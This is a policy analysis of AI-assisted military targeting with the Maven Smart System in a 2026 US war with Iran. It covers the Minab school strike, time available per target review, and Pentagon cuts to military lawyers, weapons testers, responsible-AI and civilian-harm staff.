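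The senior officers who set the thresholds and casualty limits are further removed from any one death than the analyst or commander who approved the strike. An investigation that examines each strike separately could clear everyone involved for following the rules without ever examining the officers who set them.

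## Small targeting staffs and the Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

In the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets, including a primary school. US Central Command had prepared the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that lets a few people do targeting work that used to take a very large staff. As in Gaza, the armed forces say that humans made every decision, and outsiders cannot easily learn how closely those humans examined the targets.

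### From a yellow box to a strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when drones were filming far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how the resulting platform works. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone feeds and draw a yellow box around anything they identify as a potential target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. A user can then select the target, and an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. The user chooses one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

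The person at the screen does not normally decide alone. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the Army's version of the software passes a strike request up the chain of command for approval.

Much of the time saved comes from automating the collection and transfer of data rather than the recognition of targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Automating the collection could give them much longer to think about each target. But a commander can also use the time saved to reduce staff or lengthen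 the target list, and US forces seem to have done a good deal of both.

### What language models add

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude let analysts ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action, and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the same agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats both figures from Manson's book but cites no measurements to support them.

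Several sources cited in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* said that Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders in the Iran war. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to its preparations for the strikes. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes Claude, over limits on military use, and by June it was also using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, within Maven. None of these reports links a language model to a particular target.

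A language model's mistakes can be harder to catch than a vision model's. An analyst can look at the vehicle inside a vision model's yellow box, but she would have to read 200 reports to check a summary of them. American officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Reading all of it would take 20,000 people, each reading 300 pages a day.

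### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven, from Probasco's study, is that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many consider it the most efficient in US history. The corps helped to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

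She does not explain what "performance" meant, how many targets each cell handled or how many they got wrong. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors without naming them, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team wanted to learn how the Army had built the system and did not set out to measure its accuracy. The exercises build up to live fire at practice targets, so a reviewer who overlooked a family in a building might not find out.

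The claim has also changed in the retelling. Kahn and colleagues write that units using Maven cut the *time* needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco compared the *number of staff*, and the factor of 100 is the ratio of 2,000 people to 20. Even that ratio somewhat overstates the software's effect, because it leaves out people who supported the cell from outside. At least 21 companies worked on the system, and some of their engineers sat beside the soldiers during exercises.

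Those engineers may help explain the study's most encouraging finding, which is that soldiers noticed when a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their software, whereas these soldiers had tested theirs in repeated 90-day cycles and could question the people who wrote it. Probasco recommends exempting gifted officers from normal personnel policy while they make progress on such projects, presumably so the Army does not rotate them to other posts.

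Most people who use Maven today have probably had much less practice. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS infers from Palantir's growth claims that it now has about 80,000. In October 2026, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its units.

A staff of 20 also has fewer people who might object. Many of the 2,000 must have spent their days moving data, and nobody knows how many could have questioned a target. But some handled the evidence itself, and a person copying a target from one system to another may notice a playground in the picture.

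### Minutes per target

An invented example shows how much time a small staff would have for each target. Suppose that *n* reviewers each work *h* hours a day on *N* targets, and that *k* of them must check each target separately. The time for each check, in minutes, is

$$t = \frac{60\,n\,h}{N\,k}$$

Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts would have 14.4 minutes for each of 1,000 targets if each target were checked once. The number of strikes fell after the first day. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that Stanley said under oath that Maven had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. The table assumes the same 20 reviewers for each of these figures.

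| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Minutes per target, one check | Minutes per check, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 500 | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| First month | 13,000 | about 430 | about 33 | about 17 |

The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets for the Iran war. Central Command probably used more than 20. If it used 200, they would have had 144 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets. Staff had also chosen many of the first day's targets before the war began, so they had more than 24 hours. But reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, meals and shift handovers.

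Fourteen minutes is much longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli officer spent on each name from Lavender. It could be enough to compare an old description of a building with a recent photograph, if someone is assigned to do it. Army leaders have hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people splitting that work would have 72 seconds for each decision.

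Such speed may not win wars. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, Central Command could have taken longer over many of its targets without much military disadvantage.

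### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. In the fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation describe its findings. They spoke anonymously and said they could share only part of what they knew.

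The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. By about 2016 or 2017, a wall separated the school from the compound. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media, as Military Times noted.

Bloomberg, as cited by the Los Angeles Times, reported that at least one American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Central Command drew its targets from the main database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

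Death counts differ, and most come from Iranian officials. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12. According to Lyngaas, Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed, possibly confusing the total with the number of children. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* gave an Iranian range of 168 to 180 dead and quoted an Iranian-American journalist who doubted it because only the regime had supplied figures. The later counts all include more than 100 children.

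### What investigators have found

Stewart and Ali report in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that, within days of the strike, US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Central Command then opened a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command. The general had some distance from the people who planned the strike, but Cooper, whose command carried it out, ordered the investigation.

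The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described a series of smaller failures. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. The intelligence was out of date, and some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut those teams by about 90%.

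In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion: it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and therefore a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission is not a court, as Outlook India's *UN Mission Finds 'Reasonable Grounds' To Believe US Forces Committed War Crimes* points out. The mission said US forces had acted recklessly, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building, and had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The Pentagon officials do not mention a commander in their published account. Both explanations could be true, but a false report about a person and an old label on a building would be different mistakes, which different overseers should have caught.

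On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target. In May, Cooper promised members of Congress transparency. In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, President Trump told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. According to the officials involved, the investigation had by September been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. After the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, Central Command took more than 20 months to release a summary.

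### What part AI played

People, not Maven, had created the false record years earlier by classifying the site as a military facility, and they had not corrected it. Someone later fed the record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Before the war, staff had used Maven to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes.

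The officials said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be right that the software worked as designed, but people who think a program checks the age of its data will take the absence of a warning as a sign that the data is current. This is an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not detect.

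Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally all help review a target, but any of them could have made the same assumption. It is still unknown who reviewed the school, how long they looked, or whether anyone opened a recent image.

It is also unknown whether Claude had any role in selecting the school. When Lyngaas wrote about the case in the spring, it was not yet clear that AI had contributed. The officials' later account supports the narrower claim that excessive reliance on Maven helped an old human error go uncorrected. The same error could have gone uncorrected on a paper list, though a staff working from paper would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets so quickly.

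Palantir has since given Maven a function that re-examines intelligence and flags reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. It is a sensible repair and might well have flagged the school. But it also gives users more reason to hold the belief that misled some of them before the strike, and they may stop looking for problems it misses.

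### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions. AI is not making lethal decisions." As far as anyone knows, this was true at Minab. The Pentagon's investigators have not described any machine launching a missile by itself. His assurance covers who decided, but not whether that person had accurate information or enough time.

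It may also become harder to maintain. If US forces move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", as the Pentagon's April 2026 targeting manual foresees, a strike will go ahead unless a person intervenes. One could still call this a human decision, but in a much weaker sense than Hegseth's words suggested to the senators.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* reports that the manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. An appendix states that automation does not replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The manual also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions, but does not provide them. It suggests that AI could help verify targets by comparing data from several sources. Some targeting experts want software to check targets against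 public sites such as Google Maps, a check that might have revealed the school.

Voters can't easily compare the unpublished manual with the minister's assurance. The manual is unclassified, and earlier editions appeared online, sometimes after freedom-of-information requests. But the only edition now available to the public dates from 2018. In June the Pentagon also announced new AI tools to turn intelligence into options for commanders faster. It said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously.

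### The commander's judgment as the standard

Several retired officers think the existing standard is right. David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the key issue is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. He distinguishes AI that supports the process of striking a target from AI that controls that process. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours using AI to select targets because his own staff had too few analysts and often left information unused.

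Votel's argument also has some force when it comes to protecting civilians, because unread intelligence can include evidence that a building is a school. The 2019 note about Minab was such evidence, and a system that had connected it to the target list could have prevented the strike. Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer who pressed his superiors to investigate a deadly American strike in Syria, puts more weight on data quality and validation.

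Deptula's standard makes one person answerable for each strike, but it protects much less against bad information, since a commander can exercise careful judgment about a building that is described wrongly on the screen. Gary Corn, a law professor who once helped advise the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on legal questions, sets a more demanding test. He told Lyngaas that investigators should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system used, and that commanders or their advisers have to know where their information comes from. At Minab, that would have meant asking when someone had last confirmed that the building was military.

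### A moratorium on AI targeting

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using AI, including generative AI, as a basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that people keep meaningful control, that systems work at a speed and scale the human mind can manage, and that others can trace and explain the results.

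The briefing argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that users tend to defer to it. The evidence on deference is mixed, since the experiments with West Point cadets and Israeli personnel found less of it than the briefing suggests. The argument about speed is stronger. The law of war requires attackers to take all *feasible* precautions, and a precaution may not be feasible when time is short. Human Rights Watch replies that armed forces should not be able to create time pressure and then use it as an excuse.

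Minab fits that argument well. A missile launcher may drive away while an analyst hesitates, but the school was a fixed building that had been there for years. The administration had a military reason to strike so many targets at once, since it hoped to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but that does not explain why nobody had checked the older entries in the months before.

A moratorium, however, would not have corrected the database. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list, so a slower staff working without AI might have chosen the same building. A broad ban could also stop armed forces from using software that compares images and could detect a new playground. Supporters of a ban can answer that AI's benefits for civilians are still mostly unproven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring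 group Airwars, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm.

### The September hearing

In September 2026, witnesses discussed these problems before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members that holds hearings but does not write laws. The commission opened the hearing with a story from Kirkuk in 2004, where two young men were firing a machine gun from a car to celebrate their brother's wedding. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire.

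Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time, and wanted armed forces to test this under realistic time pressure. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, worried more that investigators may be unable to reconstruct afterwards why a statistical system gave a particular answer, since small changes in its input can produce a very different one. He wanted special training for people who work with targeting and intelligence software.

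Military Times reports that Feldstein, who also testified, warned against blaming AI for everything. He said that humans decide beforehand how much civilian harm to accept, and that AI can help verify intelligence or detect changes in imagery. He was more concerned about whether the Pentagon was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes at all. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, similarly told O'Connor that a military that does not assess its strikes afterwards can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged.

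Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed requiring the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties to identify whether AI contributed to an incident. The law already requires the report to cover investigations and efforts to reduce harm, but not the role of AI. The change would give legislators a regular answer to the question House Democrats asked about Minab in March. That answer would be useful only if the Pentagon's systems recorded who reviewed each target, how long the review took, and how old the evidence on the screen was.

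## Lawyers, testers and safety staff inside the Pentagon

Anyone who reviews targets on the first day of a war relies on software that others designed and tested, and on legal rules that others interpreted. The Pentagon's military lawyers, weapons testers and a few small safety offices do much of this earlier checking. Since February 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth has dismissed some of these people and approved moving others to unrelated jobs. Many other posts in these groups have been eliminated or are vacant.

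### Control before the strike

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argued in a July 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is the least reliable way to correct a military algorithm. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, a drone spots one, and the operator can judge it only by its movement, timing and surroundings. Santoro argues that engineers can build those cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person. He adds that when a situation is so unusual that a model trained on extensive data fails, a stressed operator with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

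Somebody also has to decide how much risk of killing harmless drivers is acceptable in order to stop dangerous ones. Santoro wants doctrine, law and political leaders to settle this in advance, and the choice comes down to a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the van is dangerous, *W* the harm of striking a harmless van and *M* the harm of letting a dangerous one through. Striking causes less expected harm than holding fire when (1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which is the same as

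$$p > \frac{W}{W + M}$$

If planners count a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed threat, a van must be at least 80% likely to be dangerous to justify a strike. If they count the two as equally bad, 50% is enough. An operator who sees only the word "threat" on a screen can't tell which threshold the planners chose. Israeli officers lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they were short of targets, and an analyst checking a single name could not have reversed that decision.

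Santoro's argument is weaker where the operator can learn something that isn't in the system. He assumes the operator has no more information than the machine, but an analyst who had opened a recent photograph of the school in Minab would have had much more. He also wants operators to watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, which means waiting for rare events, something Hawley thought Patriot crews did badly. So design can't replace the person at the screen. But Santoro is right that this person can't repair a badly chosen threshold. GAO has made a related recommendation, that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans how to acquire a weapon.

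Santoro would hold engineers and procurement officers responsible for what they build and buy, but would treat an honest mistake differently from negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. That requires someone to find out which it was. Judge advocates review whether new weapons are lawful, testers find out whether they work, and safety staff study what went wrong in earlier strikes. These reviewers matter even more for software that only recommends targets, because it never reaches the senior officials who review autonomous weapons.

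### Military lawyers and the dismissals of 2025

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a Judge Advocate General, the service's top uniformed lawyer. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) explains that the president chooses these officers from those recommended by a board of officers, and the Senate confirms them. The law forbids the Defense Department from interfering with the independent legal advice they give the civilian heads of their services. It also protects the advice that judge advocates in military units give their commanders. Each service also has a general counsel, a civilian lawyer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms without a board's recommendation.

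In February 2025, a few weeks after taking office, Hegseth fired top military lawyers whom he called "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief." According to Defense One, they included the heads of all three legal corps, while Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* mentions only those of the Army and Air Force. A month later he commissioned his personal lawyer into the Navy's legal corps, according to Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026).

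"Roadblock" could describe a lawyer who holds up a lawful order with paperwork, or one who tells a commander that an order is unlawful. Hegseth's critics assume the second meaning. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force major general and judge advocate, told Military Times that Hegseth had offered no evidence of lawyers holding up decisions on the battlefield. Lepper belongs to a group of former military lawyers that formed in response to the dismissals, and much of the published criticism comes from him, but he is right about the evidence. Hegseth has complained publicly in general terms about slow and cautious advice, without giving an example of a strike that a lawyer wrongly prevented.

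The statute protects a lawyer's advice from interference but does not explicitly address whether dismissing the lawyer for giving it counts as interference. A new Judge Advocate General has the same legal right to object as the old one, but knows how the secretary described the last people to hold the job.

### The March 2026 review

In March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the services' legal offices. He said they had grown bloated over more than 20 years and drew judge advocates away from advising commanders in the field. His memo suggested that civilian general counsels handle matters such as acquisition, patents and real estate, while judge advocates keep military justice and the law of operations. The services had 45 days to report and six months to make the changes.

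In principle, this could improve the supervision of AI targeting by putting more uniformed lawyers beside the commanders who approve strikes. Aaron Brynildson, a former judge advocate who teaches law at the University of Mississippi, agreed with Hegseth that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hoped the department would move judge advocates closer to commanders without reducing their number. An unnamed department lawyer told Defense One that the aim was probably to shift legal decisions to political appointees and reduce accountability for the Pentagon's leaders. Sean Timmons, a lawyer interviewed in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026), thought the intention was to "thin out the ranks considerably."

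Hegseth's instructions can conflict with each other. *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* (Olay, 2026) reports that he said commanders need "independent" advice, and that rating chains, which determine who writes a lawyer's appraisal, should preserve that independence. He also said that everything in the legal offices would be measured by whether it makes the forces more lethal. A lawyer who prevents a strike by telling a commander that a truck is probably carrying grain has made the force slightly less lethal, but she may have done her job perfectly. Her independence depends on whether her appraisal counts that advice as a success. By May the 45 days had passed and the services' answers were still not public.

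### Judge advocates as immigration judges and prosecutors

Hegseth complained that military lawyers were stuck with civilian work while his department was lending them to the Justice Department. From September 2025, about 600 judge advocates were authorised to serve as temporary immigration judges, according to Military Times' *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026). In January 2026, dozens more began prosecuting civilians in federal courts, in cases with no direct connection to the military. A federal court held one of them, an Army lawyer, in contempt after immigration authorities released a man without returning his identity documents.

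The administration's reason for reassigning the military lawyers was a national backlog of immigration cases, and the lawyers were available. Lepper thinks they were also attractive because "they can't say no." A civilian lawyer who objects to an assignment can resign, but an officer must follow any lawful order, including one to leave a job where her objections might have mattered.

The amount of legal advice the forces lost is hard to measure. The Air Force told Defense One in December 2025 that it had 1,236 judge advocates, about nine more than a year before, and the Navy reported about 1,030, up from about 1,000. The Army gave no figures. The 600 lawyers authorised to go equal roughly a quarter of the Air Force and Navy totals combined, but some of them came from the Army, and not all of them may have gone. Nobody has published how many had been advising on targets. The legal offices'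 civilian staff shrank over the same year, from about 700 to about 550 in the Navy, so the remaining uniformed lawyers probably had more to do.

Lepper also says serving judge advocates have told him they are not asked for their views on the legal opinions behind the war in Iran and the strikes on suspected drug boats. By his account, lawyers elsewhere in the executive branch write the opinions and the judge advocates apply them. This account is second-hand and comes from a committed critic. If it is accurate, the lawyer in the targeting cell is in a similar position to the Israeli analyst who checked names after senior lawyers had already accepted the rules.

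The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal for a GAO study of how the department chose and trained these lawyers and how their absence affected readiness. The results are due by 16 April 2027. The House committee rejected an amendment to keep military lawyers out of cases with no direct military connection. Lepper, who wanted an outright ban, called the study a "half measure."

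### A panel for Congress and a panel for the secretary

Congress had set up one outside check on military law, the Military Justice Review Panel, in 2016. Its 13 unpaid members served eight-year terms. The defence secretary chose only some of them, and the rest were chosen by the attorney general, the Judge Advocates General, the leaders of both parties on the armed services committees, the chief judge of the military appeals court and the Chief Justice. The panel reported to Congress and delivered its first review, 238 pages long, in December 2024.

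On 7 March 2025 the Defense Department told the panel to stop work. It reassigned most of the staff, and by the end of April it had told the members, without explanation, that their service had "concluded". The members still sent Congress a final report on 8 May, describing what had happened.

Exactly a year later, Hegseth signed a memo creating a new panel under the department's general counsel, Earl Matthews. The panel will review the whole military legal system indefinitely and send Hegseth interim reports and updates. In the memo, Hegseth says that earlier reviews, including GAO's, were valuable but not comprehensive enough, and that he does not want to diminish the role of legal experts. The system does have problems for the panel to review. Ira Rushing, a judge advocate in the Mississippi National Guard, told Military Times that the boards that correct service records take close to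 two years to get through their backlogs.

The disbanded panel's subject was the military's criminal code, so it would not have reviewed AI targeting. The new panel's wider remit includes "command advice", which could well cover what lawyers tell commanders about strikes. This advice may therefore get more scrutiny than before, from a panel that answers to the secretary who called lawyers roadblocks. Lepper sees the change as taking oversight away from Congress. At the least, legislators used to receive this kind of review by right and will now have to ask for it.

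### The operational test office

Congress established the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The office oversees tests in which troops use a weapon in realistic conditions, judges whether the weapon works, and reports to Congress every year. Its staff include "action officers", who each follow particular weapons programmes. The office exists to oversee tests like the operational tests of Patriot software that kept reproducing the problems of 2003.

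On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. He expected to save $300 million a year and get weapons to the troops faster, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows how the office's posts changed.

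| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89 of the 126 posts. The other 37 may have been in two directorates that the reorganisation abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies, among other things. Cyber testing has regained almost all of its posts, while land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts.

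The office's list of programmes to oversee also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some programmes had finished testing, the services had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The office had about 2.1 programmes per post when it had 265 programmes and 126 posts. It now has 3.8, with 173 programmes and 45 posts, and would have 5.9 if the list had stayed at 265. These figures are rough because not every post belongs to an action officer, but they suggest that the shorter list makes the increase in workload look smaller than it is.

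Action officers told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and Hawley blames electromagnetic interference for the false missile track that led a Patriot battery to shoot down an F/A-18. Halting a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

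The office also lost its senior deputies, whose civilian rank was roughly equivalent to a two-star general's, and lower-ranking action officers took on their duties. A tester who tells a general that a weapon isn't ready needs enough standing for the general to listen, so the loss of rank affects the office's independence as well as its competence.

Fast-track programmes get the least scrutiny. In fiscal year 2024 the office received $10.6 million to extend its oversight of the middle tier of acquisition, a route that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. Action officers feared that the services could use it to avoid tests that the law requires for major weapons.

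Hegseth defended the general approach in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. The argument has some merit, because soldiers without a working defence against drones are also in danger, and two more years of testing would leave them exposed for longer. But when testers miss a fault, the soldiers who use the weapon bear the risk. GAO found no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault because of the cuts. That is only weakly reassuring, since an office with fewer experts will also detect fewer faults. GAO's figures cover weapons of all kinds, so they don't show how many AI systems have gone without proper testing.

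### Three people for responsible AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office contains a Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply its six tenets for responsible AI. The division has had authority to hire ten people since 2023, but only three posts were filled in February 2026. Dividing the department's 378 uses of AI among three people would give each 126, compared with about 38 if all ten posts were filled.

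By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its strategy for responsible AI, Military Times reports, citing GAO's October audit. A council of people working on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with, such as offices interpreting the guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The council still has no charter setting out who does what or how often it must meet.

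The ten AI projects in GAO's survey included tools that identify targets automatically. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, which is probably a good sign because it shows that those teams had at least looked for risks. It is more worrying that four projects had requirements that did not match the tenets and that three may go unmonitored after deployment. However, some projects were at an early stage and may improve.

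The ten projects GAO selected are too few to say much about the other 368. If GAO had selected them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from 12% to 74% (a 95% confidence interval). The selection wasn't random, so even that wide range may be wrong.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had done neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the AI office was being restructured under the under secretary for research and engineering. In a January speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment." GAO argues that responsible AI practices help the department adopt AI faster. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly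 says that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. This is slightly overstated, because a review sometimes ought to delay or stop a system, but safety and effectiveness do overlap, since a targeting tool that mistakes grain trucks for launchers also wastes bombs.

### The civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon wrote an action plan in 2022 to reduce civilian deaths, after news reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. According to Just Security, the plan would place specialists at the military's major commands to study where civilians live and assess harm after strikes. It also provided for independent red teams to challenge plans, partly to keep planners from misidentifying targets. The action plan comes closer to remedying automation bias than most of the department's other programmes.

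The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department's internal watchdog, reported on the plan in May. The department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's main source of expertise. Although Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, the steering committee stopped meeting, specialists left or moved to other work, and the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm that was due to open on 1 October 2025. One official at a major command said that the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another official did not want to spend resources on a programme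 that might soon change.

Some of the failure predates 2025. The inspector general also blames slow hiring and a steering committee that took until December 2024 to say which offices were responsible for which actions. But a former chief of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the programme's destruction.

The centre once had 40 civilian staff and had trained 212 people from the commands, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere. According to an account in The Intercept (2026), those who remain cannot see operations, and most of their work has no effect. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the commander of the war in Iran said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The abandoned database could have helped to corroborate them.

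Federal law requires the department to have a policy on civilian casualties and comply with it, and requires the secretary to operate the centre. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with the policy and recommended a plan to make sure it did. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and did not agree that a plan was necessary. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", as quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

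### What Congress can see

A secretary who wants less resistance from a reviewer can dismiss her, give her other work, or wait for her to leave and not replace her. Each option stops her objections, but Congress learns of some much sooner than others.

| What happened | What Congress could see early | Official account of the effects |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of the services' top lawyers, February 2025 | Who had gone, and Hegseth's reason | Senators can question the nominated successors |
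| Layoffs in the test office, May 2025 | The order and the number of posts | GAO, June 2026, 13 months later |
| Reassignment of judge advocates, from September 2025 | The approximate number approved | GAO study due April 2027, 19 months later |
| Departures from the civilian-harm programme, from February 2025 | Proposed budget cuts, but no decision | Inspector general, May 2026, 15 months later |
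| Vacancies in the Responsible AI Division, seven of ten posts by February 2026 | Very little | GAO, October 2026, eight months after the count |

Dismissal is the most visible action against these staff because it happens to a named person on a particular day. Its effect on everyone else is hard to see. Senators know that the Army's top lawyer lost his job, but they will never hear about it if a more junior lawyer then decides not to write a warning.

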